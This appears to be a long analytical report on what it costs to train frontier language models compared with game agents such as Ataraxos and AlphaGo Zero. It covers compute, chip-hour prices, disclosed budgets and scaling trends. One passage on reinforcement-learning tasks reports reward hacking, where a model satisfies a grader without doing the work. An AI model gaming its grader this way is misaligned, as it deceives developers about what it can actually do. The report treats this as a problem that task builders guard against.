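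When Grok 4 came out, it was well above the 2.4-times trend, but a year later the record had hardly moved. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after adjusting for inflation. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, so Grok 4 probably still held the record. The tenfold rise matches growth of 2.0 times a year, which is at the bottom of the confidence interval and far below the newer trend.

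The database may be missing the most expensive runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. A company could have spent $1 billion on a run without outsiders being able to estimate its cost. The known runs therefore neither confirm the forecast nor rule it out.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. This was less computing than outsiders had thought. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated the statement in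 an article the same day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the limit includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

The statement gives an upper limit for most of the year's models but doesn't identify them. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

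Nesov's estimate for the smaller Opus 4 models shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. He first guessed that their initial training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he lowered the hardware to about 25,000 H100s and now thought Anthropic had probably trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Each change roughly halves the estimated compute, bringing it to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of his original guess. But the estimated cost only halves, because an hour on an H100 costs the same in either format.

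Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also includes Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, three Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 had almost the same loss, 0.279. Yet their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Most of that improvement must have come from later training stages.

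Pre-training improved too. The loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased internal model in November. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more compute, because Anthropic set only an upper limit on compute.

Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, even if it placed no limits on its own research. If so, the cost of a final run could stop rising even as models keep improving. Computing would remain just as important, since developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

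Anthropic may not stay below the limit. The company has delayed pre-training of its next model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of what he previously expected. At $160 million for each 10²⁶ FLOP, that would cost $2.4 billion, although newer chips should make it cheaper.

### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

An H100 at 35% utilisation does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 each.

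Other reasonable assumptions give very different totals. The table uses the $1.50 to $3.00 price range from Denain and Wu's estimates, and varies the utilisation and number format. In the third row, a fifth of the operations are for reinforcement learning, at 5% utilisation.

| Assumption | H100-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% utilisation | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
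| 15% utilisation | 187 million | $280 million | $375 million | $560 million |
| 35% for four-fifths of the work, 5% for the rest | 177 million | $265 million | $350 million | $530 million |
| 35% utilisation, 8-bit numbers | 40 million | $60 million | $80 million | $120 million |

In the third row, reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the arithmetic but almost two-thirds of the chip-hours, and therefore most of the cost. Two models with the same training compute could differ in cost by a factor of two or more, depending on how their developers divided that compute between reinforcement learning and the rest of training.

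The Grok 4 estimate works out to a lower price, about $98 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. At the earlier large-data-centre figure of 1.05 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, 310 gigawatt-hours would power about 295 million H100-hours. The $490 million is then $1.66 per H100-hour, and the chips must have averaged about 48% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is high for a run that includes reinforcement learning, so the real cost may have been higher.

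The rental price is more relevant to Anthropic because it mostly rents its computing from cloud companies. But it uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and its contract prices could be well above or below $2 for an equivalent amount of computing. In 2026, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-hour, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost almost $460 million. The true hourly price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

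At 35% utilisation, Colossus 1 could complete such a run in about 11 days. A developer with that much hardware can fit many training runs into a year, so the price of one run is a poor guide to its total spending on computing.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published the chip-hours for each stage of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures for V3, and a 2025 paper in Nature gives those for R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. In both, DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for an H800, although it trained V3 on its own cluster.

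| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating examples for further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training the released model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
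| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048-GPU cluster. It is therefore comparable to the $78 million estimate for GPT-4, which is based on cloud prices, but not to Altman's "more than" $100 million if he meant the cost of developing the whole model.

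The $294,000 for R1 covers only turning an existing model, V3, into a reasoning model. Including V3's own training brings the total to about $5.9 million. R1's additional training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's. That share is probably a poor guide to newer models, because developers now put much more into reinforcement learning. Anthropic, for example, runs thousands of training environments for it, according to 机器之心.

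The published details are enough to check the V3 figure. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, each H800 would have to average 35% of its peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster, so the claim is quite plausible.

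| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Cost per 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 to 3 × 10²⁵ | $78 million (cloud price) | $260 million to $430 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million (cloud price) | $170 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million (both methods) | $98 million |

V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed only a ninth to a fifth as many operations as GPT-4. Its cost per operation was lower than GPT-4's, as expected with newer chips, but not lower than the estimate for Grok 4. The mixture-of-experts design explains much of the saving. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the same training would have taken about 18 times as much arithmetic.

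### How small a share is the final run?

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate how much of it went to final runs, Denain and Wu took these steps:

1. They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for training some months before a release. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025, for example, corresponds to its models from calendar year 2025.
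2. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range if the developer had disclosed too little.
3. They converted the compute into dollars, using a range of values for utilisation and for the price of a chip-hour.
4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges, then compared the resulting costs with the company's total spending.

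The OpenAI estimate, from an earlier analysis that used the same one-quarter delay, is about $500 million for final training runs. That includes the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025.

The error bars are wide because each repetition applies one utilisation figure and one price to all of a company's models. If the assumed price is too high, it is too high for every model, so the errors don't cancel out. The ranges for price and utilisation alone make the estimate uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. For Z.ai's 12.3%, that means a range of roughly 6% to 25%.

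MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it depends on Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 cost $18 million to train (90% confidence interval $5 million to $51 million). They call this about 40% of MiniMax's training costs, although it would be more than half of the $32 million implied by a 22.6% share. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%). The 12.2% figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

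Z.ai's share could be too high because its disclosed spending covers fees for outside computing services but not the cost of hardware the company owns. Its total spending was probably somewhat larger.

All three figures are shares of spending. The final run's share of the operations is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs and wait between runs. If OpenAI's other research achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, 9.6% of spending would pay for about 18% of the operations.

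A company that follows the leaders might skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. It can read published research, train on a leading model's answers, or learn from others that a method works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for training. But Z.ai also trails the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, with such wide error bars, can't settle the question.

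If DeepSeek-V3's final run made up between 12.3% and 22.6% of the research computing behind it, like the final runs at the two other Chinese companies, that computing would have cost about $25 million to $45 million in total. This is only a rough guide, since those shares cover all of a company's models over a year.

### Where Anthropic's computing goes

Downing reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, so R&D computing cost more than $4.4 billion in six months. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at $160 million would be less than 4% of that amount, and five such runs would be less than a fifth.

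AI companies' spending on computing has risen quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would cost about 1% of that, though the $50 billion also pays for serving users.

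In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing information about how it divides its research computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three ways to track AI development, along with how much AI research AI systems do themselves and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

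The first figures cover 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, and research driven by AI systems used about 12%. If safety work had used the same share throughout the first half of the year, it would have cost more than $260 million, compared with $160 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

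These are the company's own estimates, and a single week may not be typical, especially if a large training run was starting or ending. The two percentages also don't show how much went to final runs. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor measurements like these themselves.

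## Why does a language model need so much more computation than a game agent?

Total training compute is the number of training examples multiplied by the average computation per example. Ataraxos and Llama 3.1 405B are useful to compare because their developers published enough to calculate both factors. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, but companies have disclosed much less about most newer frontier models.

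*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens. Ataraxos learned from about 50 billion examples, each a position and the move a player made in it. It used 3,070 H100-hours, which amount to at most 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, the total if every chip had run at peak speed throughout.

| | Ataraxos | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
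| Training examples | 50 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 300 |
| FLOP per example | at most 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹² | at least 11 |
| Total FLOP | at most 1.1 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | at least 3,400 |

The gap is probably about ten times wider. The network that chooses Ataraxos's moves has 14.7 million parameters and processes a position as 93 tokens, one for each square a piece can occupy and one for predicting the result. At two FLOP per parameter per token, choosing a move takes about 2.7 billion FLOP, and learning from a move takes three times as much. Playing 208 billion moves and learning from 50 billion of them therefore took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, about 10% of what the chips could have done. By this estimate, Llama used about 120 times as much computation per example.

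### The split depends on the method and the units

DeepNash, which plays the same game as Ataraxos, learned from 5 to 10 trillion examples, between a third and two-thirds of Llama's token count. A narrow task can therefore still involve a lot of data. If each of DeepNash's TPU nodes was a single chip, its training took at most about 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of Llama's. Most of that gap comes from Llama's greater computation per example.

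In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero learned from 1.4 billion positions, about 11,000 times fewer examples than Llama, but used about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP on each, eight times as much as Llama. Nearly all of that computation went into evaluating the network 1,600 times for each move. DeepSeek-V3, which activates only 37 billion parameters per token, used 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per example, the same as the upper limit for Ataraxos.

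An example is also much larger for Ataraxos, which trains on whole boards, than for Llama, which trains on fragments of words. Measured in tokens, Ataraxos trained on about 4.7 trillion, almost a third of Llama's total. Nearly all of the gap in computation then comes from the size of the networks, since Llama has about 27,000 times as many parameters. Counting tokens is more useful than counting examples because the work per token follows directly from the number of parameters. The remaining question is why a language model has to be so large.

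### One game fits in a small network

All the game networks described so far are tiny compared with language models. Sokota and colleagues used 5.9 million parameters to choose moves in Hanabi and 6.1 million in Barrage Stratego. The Generals.io agent has 15.4 million, and AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had roughly 24 million, estimated from its layer sizes.

These sizes are partly a choice. Sokota and colleagues found a substantial trade-off in sizing Ataraxos's network, between learning more from each game and finishing each round of training quickly. A bigger network might play better, but it wasn't needed to beat the best human player.

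A language model has to store far more information than a game agent, and most of it is rarely useful. Suppose a fact comes up once in every trillion tokens of text. It would appear about 16 times in a training set of 15.6 trillion tokens, but most likely never in one of 50 billion. The developer therefore needs a lot of text to include such facts and a lot of parameters to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the connection between facts and parameters to estimate a closed model's parameter count from how much factual knowledge it shows.

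Learning rare skills also seems to require a larger model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues, who found that a model below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up its limited capacity first. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, fit this finding. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every benchmark Ruiloba Portilla examined, at every setting for how long the model reasons. Even the smaller one uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, about 245 times as many as Ataraxos's move network.

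The mixture-of-experts design gives indirect evidence that much of the information stored in a language model is unused at any moment. DeepSeek-V3, which uses this design, performed nearly as well as the best models of its time while using about 6% of its parameters on each token. A Stratego network would benefit less from the design, because most of the information it stores about the game could matter in any position.

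Model size and the amount of training text also rise together. With a fixed compute budget, a network that is too small stops benefiting from more text, while one that is too large can't be trained on enough of it. Meta chose 405 billion parameters because its experiments on smaller models suggested that this was close to the best size for its budget. A developer who wants a more capable model therefore usually has to train it on more tokens and do more computation for each one.

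### What a simulator supplies

A simulator can produce an endless supply of fresh examples, but that doesn't by itself reduce the amount of computing, as DeepNash's trillions of examples show. Generating them also takes compute. By the estimate above, Ataraxos used more than half of its arithmetic playing the games it learned from. Written text is also available in huge amounts, and a developer spends no training compute producing it.

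The simulator lets the developer choose the training examples. Self-play produces positions that the current program actually reaches, so training addresses its current mistakes. Ataraxos can discard three-quarters of its moves because the simulator can always generate more. It trained on about 3,400 examples per parameter, compared with 39 tokens per parameter for Llama. A small network trained on plenty of data takes little computation to run.

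Developers of language models have moved in the same direction. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Developers accept some waste in training to make the model cheaper to use. But there seems to be a limit to how far a model can shrink before it loses ability, and he cites one estimate that this limit is about 30% of the compute-optimal size.

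A game's developer can also revisit old positions and work out better answers for them. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Eric Jang describes picking random positions from past Go games and searching them again with his latest network. This kept his GPUs busier because they did not have to wait for a game to reach the next position. It worked moderately well, but he warned that training a network on positions it would never reach wastes capacity.

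### What a score teaches

The rules of a game produce an exact result at no cost, but only one per game. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in 208 billion moves, or about one result per 1,300 moves. The training software then has to determine which of those moves affected the result.

Jang illustrates the difficulty with two equally good copies of a Go program that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One copy wins 51 games because, in a single game, it happens to find a better move than usual. If the software reinforces every move the winner of each game made, only one move among thousands carries useful information. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because its search gives the network a target for every move, whoever wins.

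Predicting text gives the network a target at every step too. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, compares how much a model can learn from being told the right answer with how much it can learn from guessing:

information from being told the answer = −log₂ *p*

information from guessing = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens gives each a probability of 0.00001. Telling it the right token provides 16.6 bits of information. Telling it only whether its guess was right provides about 0.0002 bits on average, roughly 90,000 times less, because the guess is almost always wrong. Once the model is right half the time, both methods provide one bit.

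A language model gets more information from a page of text than a self-play program gets from the result of a long game, so by this measure pre-training is a very efficient way to learn. Yet it still needs far more computation. The breadth of what the model has to learn explains this difference much better than the clean score that a game provides.

### Long attempts and expensive graders

The clean score matters more in the reinforcement learning stage, where a language model may write more than 100,000 tokens before receiving a single score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from predicting text.

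Each attempt also takes a lot of computation. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs at least 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 500,000 tokens, about 10,000 times as much as Ataraxos needs to play a game against itself. At 100 tokens a second, the attempt would take almost an hour and a half. An average Stratego game in training took about a minute and a half, and more than 24,000 others ran at the same time.

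Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the cost of such a task at $480, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. A developer who uses the task five times across experiments and training runs would spend $2,400. At $480 each, 17 tasks cost more than training Ataraxos. Mechanize sells training tasks and argues that developers should pay for good ones, and the $15 rate is probably closer to what a customer pays than to a developer's own cost. But even at a tenth of that rate, one attempt would cost as much as about 15,000 games of Stratego self-play.

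Someone also has to build the task and its grader. Epoch AI interviewed people in this business, who consistently named reward hacking as a main concern. A model can satisfy the grader without doing the work, and preventing this takes many rounds of revision. The interviewees also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality, mainly because they had to manage more task builders and keep checking the results. Most of this is labour, so it adds more to development costs than to training compute.

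AlphaGo Zero's solution has proved difficult to copy for language models. Its search counts how often it has tried each move, but a language model almost never produces the same continuation twice, so the counts are of little use. A half-finished argument is also harder to judge reliably than a half-finished game of Go. Jang thinks some form of search may still work for language, and that mathematics is a better candidate than, say, a business negotiation.

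### How the cost grows with the size of the game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much more compute a program needs as a game gets harder. The game was Hex, which can be played on a diamond-shaped board of any size. Two players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their two sides wins. An existing program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which provides a fixed standard for comparison.

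Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and rated them using hundreds of millions of games. Training took about 500 GPU-hours and testing about 100, on RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards.

For each board size, Jones recorded the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of compute. Between random play and perfect play, a simple formula fits the results:

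Elo rating ≈ 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Perfect play has a rating of zero. On a 9 × 9 board, the formula reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. It has several consequences:

- Ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games.
- Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. From 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 is six steps, so the compute rises by a factor of 7⁶, or about 118,000.
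- The compute needed to play better than randomly also rises with each step, by a factor of about four.

Jones found no sudden jumps, and curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones. The predictions improved quickly as he included more board sizes. A researcher could therefore estimate how much computation a hard version of a game requires by running small experiments on easy versions.

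Training an agent to play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board still took very little computation. A network with 500,000 parameters was enough, and the fastest run took a little under three hours on one graphics card. But if the formula held up to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. That board is ten sizes larger than the largest one Jones tested, so the number is only an illustration, but it does show that a game with simple rules can still need a lot of computation. Game agents need less partly because they only have to beat people, which is usually much easier than playing perfectly.

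According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago also rises predictably with training compute and network size. Jang tried to use such patterns to plan his Go program but failed at first because bugs in his search had spoiled his data. He found that training first on a 9 × 9 board greatly shortened the early stage of learning on the full board.

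### Exchanging training for search

In Jones's main experiments, the programs examined 64 positions before each move. In a further experiment on the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied this number between one and 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much search, down to a minimum of one position per move.

Jones had expected search to strengthen the program with much less computation than it actually needed. The paper's explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the program's choices across all the positions it might meet.

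The gain from extra search differs between games. In Hex, ten times as much search adds roughly 425 Elo points. In Stratego, Ataraxos's network alone takes about 0.004 seconds per move. Searching for 0.26 seconds added 74 points and searching for 1.26 seconds added 123, which is only about 50 points for each tenfold increase in time. Ataraxos's search makes a single update to its strategy, so its play can't keep improving with more computing. Sokota and colleagues also warn that Elo differences can understate gaps in skill in Stratego, because good players have to randomise.

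Researchers have since studied the same exchange in language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* collects estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson of how far each technique can shift computing between training and use:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in compute during use |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
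| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Removing parts of a trained network | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Sampling many answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Sampling many answers that are expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |

The fourth row covers tasks such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. The model can make a huge number of attempts and keep one that works, so a weaker model can match a much stronger one. When checking each attempt takes a lot of work, making more attempts stops being worthwhile much sooner.

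Ruiloba Portilla has newer data on reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300 tokens. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these numbers differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. That factor is close to Jones's 15 for Hex, though this may be a coincidence, since the comparison counts tokens and a smaller model usually uses less compute per token.

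Using longer reasoning in place of pre-training works less well on hard problems. Scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute score higher at any token count. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as gpt-oss-20b did. On an easier test, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. Long reasoning can't simply replace pre-training if the model is too weak to reason well about the problem.

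More reinforcement learning may be a poor substitute for longer reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much when the model is run. In the board game Hex, about 50 times as much training compute would match the same 100-fold increase. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord's estimate rests on thin data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's ratio is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

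### The total cost over many games

How much to spend on training depends on how often people will use the program. Suppose a Hex program costs $100 to train, examines 500 positions before each move, and uses one cent's worth of computing per game. Under the trade-off Jones found, its developer could spend ten times as much on training and cut the search to a fifteenth of its size without weakening the program's play.

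| Training cost | Search cost per game | Total for 1,000 games | Total for 100,000 games | Total for 10 million games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 cent | $110 | $1,100 | $100,100 |
| $1,000 | 0.067 cents | $1,001 | $1,067 | $7,667 |
| $10,000 | 0.0044 cents | $10,000 | $10,004 | $10,444 |

The $1,000 version becomes cheaper than the $100 version after about 96,000 games. For 10 million games, the best choice lies between the second and third rows, spending about $2,600 on training and $2,200 on search.

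Epoch AI derives a general rule for this choice. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^*β* lets a developer divide the compute during use by 10^*α* without losing performance. If *T* is the training compute and *I* is the total compute during use, a small shift towards training adds an amount proportional to *βT* and saves an amount proportional to *αI*. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

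training's share of all compute = *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

For Hex, *β* is 1 and *α* is log₁₀ 15, about 1.18, so training should get 54% of the total computation. Even if *α* were twice *β*, its share would be only 67%. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to use similar amounts of computation to train language models and to run them.

As a rough check, Epoch AI used Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as generating 30 trillion with the same model, so the two amounts were close. OpenAI's estimated spending for 2024 fits the rule less well, since inference cost more than three times as much as the final training runs. The rule also assumes that a developer can predict demand and can still shift computation between training and inference.

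Language models also get more training compute because they are used so heavily. If Ataraxos makes 300 moves in a game, its search costs about 27 cents, so it would have to play around 30,000 games for search to cost as much as training did. It has played a tiny fraction of that number against people. A company whose model writes trillions of tokens a year can save money on running the model by training it more, and it has other commercial reasons to build a stronger model.

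### Games with slow simulators, and tasks without a score

If game agents need a fast simulator and an exact score to learn with little compute, removing either should make an agent weaker or increase the compute it needs. Straka's first Generals.io agent is a good test because its simulator was slow and random play almost never produced a win to learn from.

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes how Straka downloaded 347,000 recorded human games and kept fewer than 5%. In many of the discarded games, neither player was trying to win, and an agent trained on them learned to do nothing. An agent trained to imitate the good games reached about the top 150 players.

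Self-play then made it extremely aggressive. That style beat many people but failed against opponents who defended well, and the agent couldn't find a better one in the number of games it could play. Straka solved this with reward shaping. In theory, the kind he used doesn't change which strategy is best, but in practice different weights on land, armies and castles produced visibly different players, such as one that hoarded its army and another that went for castles. Training remained cheap, but the slow simulator limited how strong the agent became, and its developer had to supply knowledge by hand as a result.

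Commercial video games are harder to simulate quickly, and they allow less search. Jang points out that researchers don't have full control over StarCraft's software, so they can't easily try out a move and go back. They can instead train new programs to beat fixed opponents, then teach the main program to imitate the winners. But they have to solve many separate learning problems to get guidance like that which search provides directly in Go. OpenAI Five, which also had to learn a commercial game without search, used at least six times as much training compute as Ataraxos. The two games differ in many other ways, so the simulator probably accounts for only part of the difference in compute.

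Some language tasks can also be scored exactly. DeepSeek trained the experimental R1-Zero on problems whose answers software can check, which removed the need for human graders. But every attempt still had to pass through a network large enough to hold what V3 had learned from text. Training R1-Zero this way took 33 times as many chip-hours as Ataraxos, on top of the much larger number already used for V3.

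## Does a cheap game agent show that general ability could be cheap?

In poker, Go and Stratego, the price of superhuman play fell by a factor of 50 to 500 within a few years, mostly because researchers found better methods. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman Go for roughly $1 million, but that was far more than the task required, since KataGo later did it for a few thousand dollars, less than a hundredth as much. Perhaps language models are at the same stage now. If so, budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars mainly reflect what developers don't yet know about training, and general ability will be cheap once somebody works out how to produce it.

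The counterargument is that games are a special case. A game agent does one task and has to meet a fixed standard. It also learns from a simulator, and most work has no comparable simulator. No software can run through a lawsuit or a drug trial thousands of times a minute and report the result.

Both sides have a point because they are usually talking about different costs. Game agents are decent evidence that a level of ability gets cheaper to reach after somebody has reached it, but poor evidence of what it costs to have the most capable model in the world.

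### General ability has already become cheaper

Two general models test the argument better than any game can. GPT-4's final run would have cost about $78 million at cloud prices, and DeepSeek-V3's cost $5.6 million. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 a score of 136.5. Two years after GPT-4 came out, a model that was probably better at most things had cost a fourteenth as much to train. That is a fall of about 3.7 times a year, and the true rate for a fixed level of ability must be higher, because DeepSeek-V3 overshot GPT-4's level. (The March version presumably had some further training that the $5.6 million doesn't cover, but DeepSeek's later training stages were cheap at the time.)

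General ability can therefore get much cheaper without a simulator. But DeepSeek-V3 still cost 700 times as much as Ataraxos, and nobody knows how far the price of a GPT-4-level model can fall. If it fell sixfold every year from $78 million, it would reach Ataraxos's $8,000 in about five years, or in more than eight if it fell threefold every year. It may never fall that far, because a language model needs many parameters to store its factual knowledge, and a developer has to train all of them.

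### How fast the prices fall

DeepNash played its ranked games in April 2022, and Ataraxos played at the world championship in August 2025. In those three and a third years, the cost of training a strong Stratego program fell from between $3 million and $4.5 million to under $8,000, a factor of roughly 375 to 563:

annual rate = (cost ratio)^(1 ÷ years) = 375^(1 ÷ 3.33) to 563^(1 ÷ 3.33) ≈ 5.9 to 6.7

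So the cost fell roughly sixfold a year. This number is shaky because it comes from a single pair of programs and DeepNash's cost is a rough estimate. Part of the fall also came from Ataraxos's newer chips. The number of operations the chips could have done fell less, by about 60- to 90-fold in total, or 3.4 to 3.9 times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a comparable estimate for language models. They put models on a single capability scale and assumed that

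capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. To measure *k*, they looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

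The estimate is very uncertain. It is a fourfold fall based on Llama 2 alone and a twentyfold fall based on Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall a year. The formula also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in huge ones. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this, and the assumption matters here because a frontier run uses tens of thousands of times as much compute as a cheap game agent.

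The price of using a model has fallen faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had found a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

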